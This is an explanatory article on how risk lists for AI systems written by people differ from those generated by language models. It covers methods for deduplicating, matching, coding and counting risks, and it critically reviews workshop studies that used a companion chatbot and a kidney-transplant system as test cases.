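# How risk lists written by people differ from risk lists written by AI

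## What a risk identification exercise is

Risk identification is the first step of a risk assessment. It involves listing the ways a system could cause harm, before judging how likely or serious each one is. For AI systems, it is usually part of an impact assessment, a wider review that also covers benefits and mitigations (measures that prevent or reduce harm). The European Union's AI Act requires some form of risk assessment for certain systems.

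Until recently, people wrote these lists. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of them and contribute to many others. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a commercial product from 4Strat that combines brainstorming methods with AI risk generators and has the European Commission among its users. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes several similar research tools. One of them, Farsight, shows people who are prototyping an AI application which harms it might cause and to whom. A group of people and a model may list different risks when given the same task.

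### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday safety work, a hazard is a source of possible damage, such as a wet floor. Harm is the damage itself, such as a broken wrist. Risk is the chance that the hazard leads to harm, usually taken together with how bad the harm would be.

People who write about AI use these words more loosely. Rao and colleagues take their definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, which defines a risk as the possibility that harm will occur and says it becomes a harm once it has done damage. They add that some writers use the terms interchangeably. People in workshops also mix them, so an entry on a "risk list" may name a hazard (the chatbot invents medical facts), a harm (a user stops taking her tablets) or the whole chain from one to the other.

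Rating risks is a separate job from listing them, and often other people do it. In the workshops that Govers and colleagues ran, teams wrote down impacts, and afterwards five expert annotators scored each one for plausibility, probability, severity and several other qualities. The two jobs overlap a little in practice, since a team that rejects an idea as silly has already judged it.

Raters can correct for a far-fetched risk by giving it a low score, but they can't score a real risk that the team never thought of. Whoever plans the mitigations then works from the same incomplete list.

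*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. In its survey, each expert scored between 12 and 16 cards, each describing one risk. In separate interviews, the researchers asked seven specialists what was missing, and the specialists added 19 risks across three products. One was that a child might tell a talking toy about abuse and tell nobody else, so no school or police officer would hear of it. People can therefore add missing risks when somebody sets aside time to look for them. However, the claim that they rarely do so is based on the order of the steps, not on a count of how often real assessments include such a search.

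### One chatbot, three formats

Govers and colleagues used Salieri, a conversational agent that offers companionship and emotional support by voice, as their main test case. They asked teams of four to seven people to imagine working for the company behind it and to put their ideas on sticky notes on a shared online whiteboard. Each entry had to be specific enough for another developer to understand it unaided and build a fix. "Mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough because a developer could respond by, for instance, building in pauses for reflection.

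Every team generated ideas, colour-coded them as positive, negative or neutral, grouped them, and proposed mitigations for the negative ones. The teams differed in how they generated the ideas.

In free-form brainstorming the team starts with an empty canvas. For the first half of the session people write whatever occurs to them, and in the second half they sort the notes and add more specific ones. Psychologists have known the weaknesses of this format for decades: people lose ideas while they wait for others to finish speaking, and they keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A free-form board for Salieri might hold entries like these, which are invented for illustration:

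- Gives wrong advice about coming off antidepressants
- Company staff read private conversations
- Teenagers lie about their age to get an account

The entries need have nothing to do with one another.

In the Futures Wheel, the same team traces the effects of a single development step by step. The team writes the development in the middle of the board, in this case that chatbot companions will become mainstream, and asks what happens next. It adds an answer only if everyone finds it plausible. The team draws a ring around these first-order effects and asks the same question of each to find second-order effects, then repeats the question to find third-order effects. For example, nightly talks with the chatbot might lead to fewer calls to friends, who might then stop calling.

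Fröhling and colleagues had people use the method individually on screen and published the entries that participants wrote without AI help about a companion chatbot. One layperson wrote "Human support networks fail". People who build or design software wrote entries including "People become even more lonely than before" and "Family relationship problems".

Empathy Mapping starts from a person. The team picks a user and fills in what that user sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels, in that order, and then draws risks out of the answers. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two users, one whom the team found easy to relate to and one whom it did not. Suppose the user is a retired lorry driver whose wife died last year. Some invented entries:

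- Does: talks to Salieri until two in the morning and misses his walk with the neighbours
- Thinks: "It never gets tired of me. My son does."
- Feels: panic when the app is down

From these, the team might identify the risk that he withdraws from his family because the companion is easier to be with, or the risk that an outage cuts off his only evening conversation.

The format of the exercise affects which risks are listed, whoever writes the list. Empathy Mapping focuses on one person's life, while the wheel directs attention outwards, with some loss of credibility. For the chatbot, annotators rated the plausibility of risks from Empathy Mapping at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.69 for risks from the wheel's first ring and 3.32 for those from its third.

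### Three levels of harm, and the separate matter of time

Comparing risk lists requires a way to sort their items. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks by subject into six areas, including misinformation, malicious uses and harms from human-like conversational agents. Weidinger and colleagues warned that they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time.

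Two years later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a scheme that matters more for comparing people with models. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* describes three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Their example was misinformation. Testing the model alone can show whether it tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and in what setting, and whether public trust in shared media suffers depends on the surrounding institutions.

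They designed the layers to organise safety tests, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why human labellers disagree, still presents them that way. Other researchers have borrowed the layers to sort the harms themselves. Rao and colleagues, for instance, describe them as a guide to the context in which a harm originates. Used like this, the scheme gives three kinds of risk:

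- A capability risk is a harm that comes from what the system itself does badly or can be made to do. Salieri tells a user that it is safe to stop a medicine overnight.
- An interaction risk comes from how people use the system or relate to it. A user trusts Salieri so much that he no longer consults his doctor.
- A systemic risk is a harm to society, institutions or markets that builds up from wide use. Counselling services close because officials assume that chatbots have taken over the work.

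The categories overlap, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. All three examples could result from one wrong answer about medicine, and two careful people might file the same sticky note under different headings, depending on its wording.

The layers have no chronological order, so a systemic risk is not necessarily far in the future. Some effects on individual users appear only after long exposure, and harm to a whole society can happen overnight. A long-horizon risk, one that appears only after years or after a chain of intermediate effects, can therefore belong to any layer. The examples in this table are again invented.

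| Level | Sudden | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One reply recommends a dangerous dose | The crisis-line numbers it learned in training go out of date over several years |
| Interaction | A user in an emergency messages the chatbot instead of calling an ambulance | A user gradually loses the habit of settling arguments with friends |
| Systemic | A faulty update upsets millions of users on the same evening and swamps crisis lines | Public money for counselling shrinks as officials come to rely on chatbots |

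The Futures Wheel tends to combine how late an effect appears with how far it reaches beyond the individual user, because its outer ring represents both. Readers of a finished wheel have to work out whether each entry is slow, broad, or both.

### How a language model writes a list

A language model needs two pieces of text to produce a list: a description of the AI use and an instruction, which can be simple. Govers and colleagues built a brainstorming tool on GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI. They told the model that it was a participant in a brainstorming exercise and an expert on recent AI. They then asked it for one specific risk in fewer than ten words, phrased as a verb and an object, with a tag naming one of six categories much like those of 2021. They also gave it a good example, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality", and a bad one, "Creates bias in the system".

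Fröhling and colleagues had a model complete a whole Futures Wheel. They simulated six participants by instructing copies of the model to answer as people with different attitudes to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. Each copy worked through three rounds without seeing the others' results, then labelled its results as risks, benefits or unclear. Another model removed duplicates. One remaining entry on the companion chatbot was that "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", which leads to "weakened societal stability".

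A model given the same instruction twice produces different lists because it builds its answer piece by piece and, at the settings used here, picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. Fröhling and colleagues therefore ran their procedure 30 times for each product. In their stability test, a run produced about 81 consequences on average, with a standard deviation of 9. As they pooled more runs, the number of distinct risks grew, then began to level off after about 20 runs.

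The mix of subjects hardly changed between runs, however. When the researchers sorted the risks into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal categories, the average similarity between runs was above 0.95. A single run therefore understates how many risks a model can produce, but gives a fair picture of which subjects it favours with that instruction.

### Who wrote the list

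A human-only list comes from people working without a model, an AI-only list comes from a model alone, and a mixed list comes from people who could use a model's help. Fröhling and colleagues collected all three kinds. They had 48 people work without AI and let another 36 ask for AI suggestions. The second group covered only three of the four products, leaving out the companion chatbot.

These labels are imprecise. People shape even an AI-only list by writing the description, choosing the instruction and deciding that one simulated participant should be alarmed and another enthusiastic. Mixed lists vary even more. In the AI-assisted teams that Govers and colleagues observed, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model.

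A model can also supply risks before the people begin. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), teams received a ready-made list of risks, a step called seeding, and then did a Futures Wheel exercise on a chatbot companion. Some teams got a list that simulated agents had generated, so what those teams wrote counts as mixed. Others got a list from practitioners, so their seed also came from people.

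The two studies that most directly address whether people and models name different kinds of harm disagree. Govers and colleagues found that the risks people named were more systemic, while Fröhling and colleagues found that the AI agents' risks were. Both studies used a companion chatbot as a test case, and they share an author, Daniele Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs.

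## How two lists of risks are compared

Suppose people at a workshop and an AI model each list the risks of a companion chatbot. Before comparing the lists, researchers have to decide what counts as a single risk, when two entries mean the same thing, and which category each entry belongs to. Any of these decisions can change which list they find to be longer, broader or more systemic.

The people and the AI also need to be given the same task. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared product ideas from people and models. They point out that earlier studies often gave the model an instruction that the human participants never received, so we can't tell whether it would have helped people just as much.

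### Splitting entries and removing duplicates

People don't always write one risk per line. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, a layperson thinking about a griefbot (a chatbot that imitates a dead relative) entered "Interference with everyday activities / more counseling needed". In the published list, this is one risk, and "More counseling needed" appears three lines later as another. If a researcher splits the longer entry at the slash, the list gains an item that duplicates the later one.

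The simulated participants' entries raise a different problem because each one pairs a consequence with the impact it leads to. One chatbot entry reads "Market entry barriers increase substantially", leading to "slower deployment of innovative mental health AI solutions worldwide". Fröhling and colleagues counted each such pair as one risk. Counting the two halves separately would double the model's list but hardly change the people's list, because most of its entries are short phrases such as "Become more withdrawn". Researchers therefore need to decide how to split entries before they count them, and apply the same rule to both lists.

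Fröhling and colleagues used a model to remove duplicates by finding pairs of items with "exactly the same meaning". The process started with one simulated participant's risks and added from each later participant only the risks not already on the list. Human entries went through the same process. For the griefbot, removing duplicates cut an average run from 58 risks to 47.

Merging only risks with "exactly the same meaning" leaves near-duplicates in a list. The published list of 21 chatbot risks includes both "Widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems" and "Mental health emergencies rise globally", which leads to "increased burdens on healthcare systems and public safety sectors". Many human editors would merge these. If a model tends to repeat itself on one theme, each remaining near-duplicate makes its list look longer and more focused on that theme.

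Merging can also affect the later coding. In one run the model treated "Social support networks weaken" and "Traditional social support networks weaken globally" as the same risk, which seems right. But a coder is more likely to label the version with "globally" as systemic, and which version stays depends on the order of the simulated participants.

Fröhling and colleagues checked that the removed items were the ones most similar in wording to others on the list. This check helps catch items merged by mistake, but it can't find duplicates that the model missed because they were worded differently.

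### Matching items across the lists

Comparing 40 risks with 50 by hand means looking at 2,000 pairs. For longer lists, researchers usually use text embeddings. An embedding is a long row of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar rows. The cosine similarity of two rows is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Researchers can then treat every pair above a chosen threshold as a match.

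*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) and *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which studied how soon models start to repeat themselves, both used a similarity threshold of 0.8. That threshold would have been questionable for the risk lists of Fröhling and colleagues. Their model merged "Social communication abilities weaken across populations" with "Interpersonal communication abilities weaken at scale", but a threshold of 0.8 would have kept them as two risks because their similarity was 0.75.

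Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because people and models write differently. Deng and colleagues give two examples from their fitness study. Two people advised eating plenty of fruit, but one added vegetables and the other named apples, oranges, bananas and cherries. Their ideas had a similarity score of 0.37. A model proposed two different products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Any threshold between those scores gets both pairs wrong. Such errors make people's ideas look more varied than they are and the model's ideas look less varied. Deng and colleagues sorted each idea on three dimensions of meaning instead of using embeddings.

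In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) compared machine-generated risks with 244 risks that AI practitioners had written about a companion chatbot. For each human-written risk, they used embeddings to find the five most similar machine-generated ones, then checked the resulting pairs, more than 1,000 in all, by hand. They found a match for 108 of the 244, or 44%. This method is much more reliable than using a similarity threshold alone, but it would miss any true match ranked below fifth. They also allowed one machine-generated risk to match several human ones, so a vague entry such as "harms mental health" could match many specific ones.

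Zhou and colleagues then evaluated quality using only the matched risks. This is a reasonable way to compare systems on the risks they share, but it leaves out the risks that only one side listed, which are the main subject of a comparison between people and models.

A comparison can also measure how similar items are instead of judging whether they match. For each of 200 human product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the cosine distance (one minus the similarity) to the nearest idea in a model's pool. When the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478. The distance for the human idea that was hardest to match fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The larger pool was somewhat closer to the human ideas overall, but some were still far from anything in it. Part of the remaining distance may come from differences in wording,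 for the reason Deng and colleagues give.

### A worked example

Suppose people list 40 distinct risks, a model lists 50, and careful readers find that 20 appear on both lists. A is the number of risks on the people's list, B is the number on the model's list, and M is the number of matches.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct risks on the two lists together (the union) | A + B − M | 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 |
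| Overlap (the Jaccard index) | M / (A + B − M) | 20 / 70 = 0.29 |
| Model's coverage of the people's list | M / A | 20 / 40 = 50% |
| People's coverage of the model's list | M / B | 20 / 50 = 40% |
| Estimated number of risks in all | A × B / M | 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 |

The Jaccard index is 0 when two lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical. It depends heavily on the lists' lengths. If the model had listed 400 risks, including all 40 of the people's, the index would still be only 0.1. Coverage, the share of a reference set that a list contains, handles that case better. The reference set can be the other list, as here, or an outside catalogue of known risks. If it is a catalogue, any risks the catalogue omits don't count towards a list's coverage.

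The last row of the table is a capture-recapture estimate. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If 40% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. In the example, 20 of the model's 50 risks, or 40%, were already on the people's list. The people's 40 risks would then be about 40% of the total, which makes the total about 100. The two lists together contain 70 different risks, so about 30 would be on neither list.

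This reasoning holds only if a risk found by people is no more likely than any other to appear on the model's list. In practice it is more likely, because some risks are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. Suppose there are really 240 risks, 40 of them obvious and 200 obscure. People list 30 of the obvious ones and 10 of the obscure ones, and the model lists 25 of each. If each side's picks within each group are random, the expected number of matches is 30 × 25 / 40 = 18.75 among the obvious risks and 10 × 25 / 200 = 1.25 among the obscure ones, or 20 in total. The estimate is again 100 risks, which would leave 30 that neither side found, when there are actually 170.

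Models learn from text that people wrote, so they probably share some of people's blind spots. Fröhling and colleagues likewise warn that language models tend to reproduce majority views and familiar narratives. In their study, neither the simulated participants nor the experts and laypeople who did the exercise listed any environmental risks. The electronic waste from millions of AI toys came up only in an interview with a specialist.

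The estimate comes out too low when both lists tend to miss the same risks. Overlooked matches make it too high. If the readers in the example had overlooked five matches and counted 15, the estimated total would be 133, with 58 undiscovered risks instead of 30. If the matching is careful, the 30 is best read as a rough minimum.

*Prompting Diverse Ideas* applies a related calculation to a single model, using the rate of repeated ideas to estimate how many different ideas the model could eventually produce. According to the paper, this estimate covers only the ideas a particular technique can reach, which may be far fewer than the ideas that exist.

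### Sorting items into categories

To find out whether a list leans towards systemic harms, a person or model has to label every item. Researchers call this coding, and they call whoever does it a coder. A good coding scheme has written definitions and a rule for items that fit two categories. Without such a rule, one coder could put "Wealth inequality grows larger", which an expert wrote with AI help, under economic harms and another could put it under social harms.

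The usual test is to have two or more coders label the same items independently. The percentage on which they agree can mislead when one category is common. Suppose each of two coders labels 10 of 100 risks systemic and the remaining 90 something else, and they give the same label to 90 risks. That looks excellent, but they agree on only five of the systemic ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

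κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Such mediocre agreement would be a weak basis for claims about systemic risks. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works for any number of coders. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

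Three of the researchers in the study by Fröhling and colleagues sorted 75 consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73. Three language models doing the same job reached 0.91. Models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so their higher agreement does not show that they were more accurate. The researchers' majority verdict is a better check on accuracy. The model used in the study labelled as risks all 25 consequences that the majority considered risks, plus two that the majority had found unclear. Telling a risk from a benefit is fairly easy, however, and a model that does it well may still struggle with the harder task of telling a systemic risk from an interaction risk.

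Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often researchers reach a wrong conclusion when they use models to label data. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models they tried, and about half were wrong with small models. The most common error was missing a real difference. The rate of wrong conclusions ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models when they classified ideology or the framing of an issue. Deciding whether a harm is systemic is probably more like classifying framing than detecting humour.

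These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones made fewer errors, so current models may do better. Some of the other findings are less likely to change as models improve. How well human coders agreed on a task did not predict how risky it was to give that task to a model. A researcher could also produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the instruction. Researchers therefore need to choose the model and wording before anyone sees the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds that companies may change their models without notice, and then nobody can repeat the coding.

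The greatest danger in comparing people with models is a coder that treats the two kinds of text differently. For example, 30% of the risks on each list might be systemic, but the coder might recognise 95% of them on the model's list, where the entries contain words like "global" and "institutions", and only 60% on the people's list, where the language is plainer. If it makes no other mistakes, the measured shares will be 28.5% and 18%, even though the true shares are equal. To catch this, researchers need to check the coder against human labels on a sample from each list.

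Risk lists are short enough that people could code them entirely by hand. The practitioners' list that Zhou and colleagues used has 244 entries, which would take two coders a few days at most. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, while mixing human and model labels without a statistical correction gave 30–40%.

Some comparisons involve no counting. Govers and colleagues write that they "thematically observed" more systemic risks from people than from the AI, and they give no numbers by category. Two researchers went through the workshop material in three rounds, so this is an informed impression and may well be right. But a reader can't tell whether the difference was 55% against 45% or 90% against 10%, or whether a few memorable entries shaped the impression. If the entries are coded and counted, another researcher can apply the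 same definitions to them and check the result, though the count can still be wrong if "systemic" is poorly defined.

### Share, number and spread

Once every item has a label, the simplest measure is the category share:

category share = items in the category / all items on the list

A longer list can contain more systemic risks even if they make up a smaller share of it. This happened when Fröhling and colleagues asked medical professionals about the risks of a hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. Six professionals working alone listed seven risks, and the raters judged all seven systemic. Six others, who could ask for AI suggestions, listed 32 risks, of which the raters judged 20 (63%) systemic.

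Which number matters depends on the purpose. The share shows what a source tends to list and roughly what a reader will find in the first ten entries. Someone planning mitigations may care more about the 20 risks than about the percentage, if they have time to read all 32.

Researchers also want to know how evenly a list spreads over the categories. A common measure is the normalised Shannon diversity index:

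H = −(Σ p ln p) / ln k

p is the share of items in each category, k is the number of categories, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum runs over all categories, and empty categories add nothing. H is 0 if all items fall into the same category and 1 if all categories have the same number of items.

Fröhling and colleagues sorted 25 of the simulated participants' chatbot risks into six categories: 16 social, four legal, two economic, two technological, one political and no environmental. The shares are 0.64, 0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 and 0. The sum of p ln p is −1.11, and dividing 1.11 by ln 6, which is 1.79, gives an H of 0.62. If they had left out the empty environmental category and used k = 5, the same list would have scored 0.69, so two studies can compare their values only if they use the same categories. H also doesn't depend on which categories contain the most risks, so swapping the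 social and legal counts would still give 0.62. Short lists tend to score low because they are less likely to include risks from the rarer categories. One remedy is to draw random samples of equal size from both lists and compare those.

### Having people rate the risks

Raters score each risk and sometimes judge whether it is systemic. They should not know whether a person or a model wrote the risk, since their opinion of AI could affect the score. Fröhling and colleagues hid the source from their raters. Govers and colleagues describe attention and comprehension checks for their raters but do not mention blinding in their main account.

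Even when the author's name is hidden, a rater may well guess the source from the style after a dozen cards. The simulated participants wrote phrases like "regulatory fragmentation", while a layperson wrote "A lot of people could die". An editor could first rewrite all entries in one style, but that might change what they mean.

The comparison also works best when the same people rate both lists. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, 170 experts rated the simulated participants' risks and a separate group of 120 rated the human ones. Both groups were screened the same way, but people often score an item relative to the others they have just seen. Raters may become stricter about what counts as systemic if they read only sweeping societal harms, or more generous if they read only personal ones. Only the seven specialists in the interview study rated risks from both sources.

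Govers and colleagues measured agreement between raters using Kendall's W, which was 0.71 overall on a scale from 0 to 1. W measures how similarly raters order the items, so two raters can have a perfect W even if one scores every item two points higher than the other. That difference doesn't bias the comparison as long as both raters rate both lists.

The size of the gap between two lists can depend on how the raters' votes are combined. For the griefbot, 78% of the individual ratings of the simulated participants' risks were "systemic", against 52% for risks from people working without AI. Fröhling and colleagues also give the share of risks that counted as systemic after the votes were combined, and there the gap is much wider: 97% for the simulated participants, 43% for laypeople and 12% for experts. Combining votes tends to widen the gap because a risk that 78% of raters call systemic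 easily passes a majority rule, while one that divides the raters almost evenly may fail by a single vote. Reports should therefore give both the share of ratings and the share of risks.

### How many independent observations there are

A comparison of several hundred risks is a smaller study than it sounds, because risks from the same source resemble one another. If one member of a team mentions suicide early on, half of the team's risks may concern mental health. Deng and colleagues describe the same pattern in models. Once a model has proposed a fitness device that tracks progress, its next ideas tend to involve tracking as well.

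In a Futures Wheel, later consequences depend on earlier ones by design. In one wheel that Fröhling and colleagues publish, 19 first-order consequences led to 60 second-order ones, which led to 100 third-order ones. A different set of 19 first-order consequences might have led to very different third-order ones.

Statisticians can estimate how much information such clustered items contain:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

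A list of n risks contains about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones, where m is the average number of risks per team and r is the correlation between risks from the same team. In a workshop experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 204 risks from 11 teams, or about 18.5 per team. If r were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, those 204 risks would be equivalent to about 45 independent ones. If r were 1, they would be equivalent to 11. Recruiting more teams therefore adds much more information than asking the same teams for more risks.

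The study by Govers and colleagues is even more limited. Its ten evaluation workshops covered ten combinations of product, brainstorming method and AI help, with one team for each. Six teams worked on the chatbot, three with the AI tool and three without. Three teams can be chosen from six in 20 ways, so even if every AI-assisted team had done better than every other team, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. Govers and colleagues analysed the ratings of hundreds of individual items. They list method and AI condition as the predictors but do not mention a term for the team. An analysis without that term can make a difference between a few teams look far more certain than it is.

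A single run of a model is the counterpart of a team of people. Researchers can easily repeat runs until new ones add almost nothing, a point known as saturation. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* found that each new batch contained a smaller share of ideas the model had not already produced, a plateau like the one that Fröhling and colleagues neared after about 20 runs. The position of the plateau depends on the rule for duplicates, because a looser definition of "the same risk" makes a model appear to run out of new risks sooner.

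Saturation also applies only to one model with one instruction. When Fröhling and colleagues tried three models on the same task, two produced a little over 80 consequences per run and GPT-5 produced about 122. Thirty runs of one model give a precise picture of that model, but they are closer to a single observation about language models in general. Trying a second model would add more to a general claim than another thirty runs of the first.

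## Team workshops in which people named the more systemic risks

Govers and colleagues wanted to know when an AI assistant should join a team's brainstorming session, what it should do there, and whether the people or the assistant should start the exchange. They did not set out to compare the risks that people and models name, and that comparison takes up only one sentence of their results and half a sentence of their discussion. How strong it is as evidence depends on how the workshops ran.

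### Fifteen workshops

In June and July 2025, 82 people took part in 15 workshops in Cambridge, Oxford and London. Each workshop lasted an hour and three quarters, and nobody attended more than one. The researchers used the first five, with 28 people, to design the assistant. Two teams in these workshops worked on the companion chatbot Salieri without any AI, then said they would have liked an extra team member with ideas, an expert to refine the notes already on the board, and someone to sort the notes into groups.

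The researchers built an assistant that did all of this and gave it to the other three design teams. People disliked that it posted an idea every five to seven minutes. One participant found it "patronising", and another said most of the group found the pop-ups intrusive. The final version responded only when asked. It could give a hint of a few words, write a whole risk, benefit or mitigation, or build on a note the team had selected. It also grouped notes by theme and looked up real incidents, such as romance fraud involving chatbots. Everything except the incident search ran on a version of GPT-4.1 dated April 2025.

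The ten evaluation workshops, with 54 people, compared teams that had this final version with teams that had no AI. Six teams worked on Salieri, using free-form brainstorming, the Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping. The two structured methods did clearly better than free-form brainstorming, so the last four teams used only those. These teams worked on ArcLight, a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. The researchers chose ArcLight as a contrast to the chatbot because it involves a physical device and falls into the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. They placed the chatbot in the limited-risk category.

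The researchers gave every team the same brief, which was to list risks that a team of developers could realistically address. They also showed everyone the criteria that raters would later use to score the notes. This probably discouraged people from listing sweeping harms to society. The Futures Wheel instructions were looser and allowed effects not directly tied to the product.

### How the risks scored

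Five raters scored each item. They came from a pool of 90 people the researchers recruited on Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. All of them used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. Their scales included "uniqueness", which measured whether a risk is specific to this use of AI or would apply to many others, and "engagement", which measured how easy the rater found it to engage with the risk or apply it.

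| Risks only | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86* | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Probability (1–7) | 4.83* | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56* | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Engagement (1–5) | 3.76* | 3.55 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Uniqueness (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96* | 1.75 |
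| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

An asterisk marks a score that differed significantly from the score without AI. For the chatbot, the risks from AI-assisted teams scored higher on everything except uniqueness and novelty. For the kidney system, only uniqueness differed. With so few teams, these differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

None of the six scales measures how far a harm reaches or how long it takes to appear, so a list could score higher on all of them while becoming less systemic. It might even score higher because it became less systemic. In these workshops, effects further out on the Futures Wheel tended to get lower plausibility scores, so a team could raise its average plausibility score by listing only faults in the model.

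The assistant also seems to have helped less with risks than with mitigations and benefits. The AI-assisted chatbot teams wrote 16 more risks than the teams without AI, but 24 more mitigations (78 against 54) and 39 more benefits (68 against 29). In total, they wrote 242 items against 163 (48% more), as Govers and colleagues report.

The figure for the kidney system is harder to reconcile with the table. The text reports 22% more impacts with AI, but the table's totals are 138 with AI and 98 without, an increase of about 41%. The figure in the text may describe only the benefits, which rose 22%, from 27 to 33.

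The kidney teams also differed in size. The two with AI had 14 members in total and the two without had 11, so the AI-assisted teams listed slightly fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). Risks per person is an imperfect measure because people in larger teams wait longer to speak, but four extra risks from three extra people is very weak evidence that the assistant helped anyone find risks. The chatbot teams were almost equal in size, with 15 people against 14. Their 16 extra risks come to about five per team, and one productive team could have listed them all.

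Raters scored a risk's uniqueness by whether it is specific to companion chatbots. Govers and colleagues argue that the AI-assisted teams' ideas were diverse because these teams wrote more items with the same average uniqueness. This doesn't follow, because ten versions of "users fall in love with Salieri" could all get the top score while barely differing from one another.

Among the chatbot teams, participants with the AI assistant reported less anxiety after the session than those without it (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more confidence in carrying out a risk assessment (3.80 against 3.03). They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97), although they had just listed more of its risks. The kidney teams showed no such significant differences.

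### The observation about systemic risks

In their results, Govers and colleagues call the risks that people wrote "more systemic and longitudinal" than the AI's, which "predominantly targeted model capability risks". In the discussion, they describe the AI's risks as tending towards legal or model-capability themes.

They define neither "systemic" nor "longitudinal". "Longitudinal" usually describes research that follows the same people over time, and here it presumably means harms that develop slowly. The best clue to what they mean by "systemic" is in their instructions for the Futures Wheel, which give an increase in mental health issues as an example of an impact that may be systemic and not directly tied to the AI use. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, uses a broader definition. It builds on the three layers of Weidinger and colleagues and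 counts as systemic any consequence that spreads beyond the individual job task. A change in how one hospital ward plans its shifts could be systemic under that definition, though it would hardly be a harm to society, institutions or markets.

The remark about legal themes makes the definition of "systemic" matter more. A legal risk can come from what the chatbot does, such as "Gives medical advice without the required licence", or it can concern institutions, such as "No law settles who is liable when a companion harms someone" (both examples are invented). If many of the assistant's legal risks were of the second kind, its list was more systemic than the sentence in the results suggests.

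It is also unclear how closely anyone compared the risks themselves. Govers and colleagues describe two coders looking for themes in the participants' written answers, with notes and audio transcripts as support. Those answers were mostly about the workshop and the assistant, and the paper describes no step in which the coders sorted every risk into a category.

The researchers could have sorted and counted the risks, because they knew who had written each one. The assistant marked its notes with special symbols, and an appendix figure compares the semantic similarity of AI-generated and human-generated items. That comparison wouldn't show whether people's risks were more systemic, since two texts can differ in meaning without either being more so. The symbols also let anyone reading the board see which notes came from the AI, and a reader who expects a model to list mostly technical faults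 will probably remember the notes that fit that expectation.

There were also few AI-written notes. The assistant contributed under a quarter of ideas overall. If the same was true of risks, it wrote at most 35 of the 142 on the AI-assisted teams' boards, while people wrote well over 200 across the ten workshops.

The model also did not produce those 35 or so risks independently. The team decided when to ask for them, and the software passed the contents of the board to the model so that it would not repeat them. If people had already written about loneliness and dependence, the model had to suggest other risks. If it had written a list for Salieri from an empty board, that list might have contained far more social harms.

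The quality scores can't fill this gap, because they compare teams with and without AI, and people wrote most of the notes in both groups. A rough calculation shows how much this can differ from comparing people's risks with the assistant's. Suppose the people in the AI-assisted chatbot teams wrote risks with the same average plausibility as the teams without AI, 3.56, and the assistant wrote a quarter of the list. For the team average to reach 3.86, the assistant's risks would have had to average 4.76 out of 5. That is implausibly high, given that the best brainstorming method averaged 4.03. More likely, the people in those teams also wrote higher-scoring risks, either because the assistant helped them or because they would have done so anyway.

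### Forty risks on two sheets

Zhou and colleagues reused the workshop data and printed a small sample of 20 chatbot risks on an information sheet for new teams. They sorted the risks under three headings close to the layers of Weidinger and colleagues. A second sheet shows 20 risks from Zhou and colleagues' network of simulated stakeholders.

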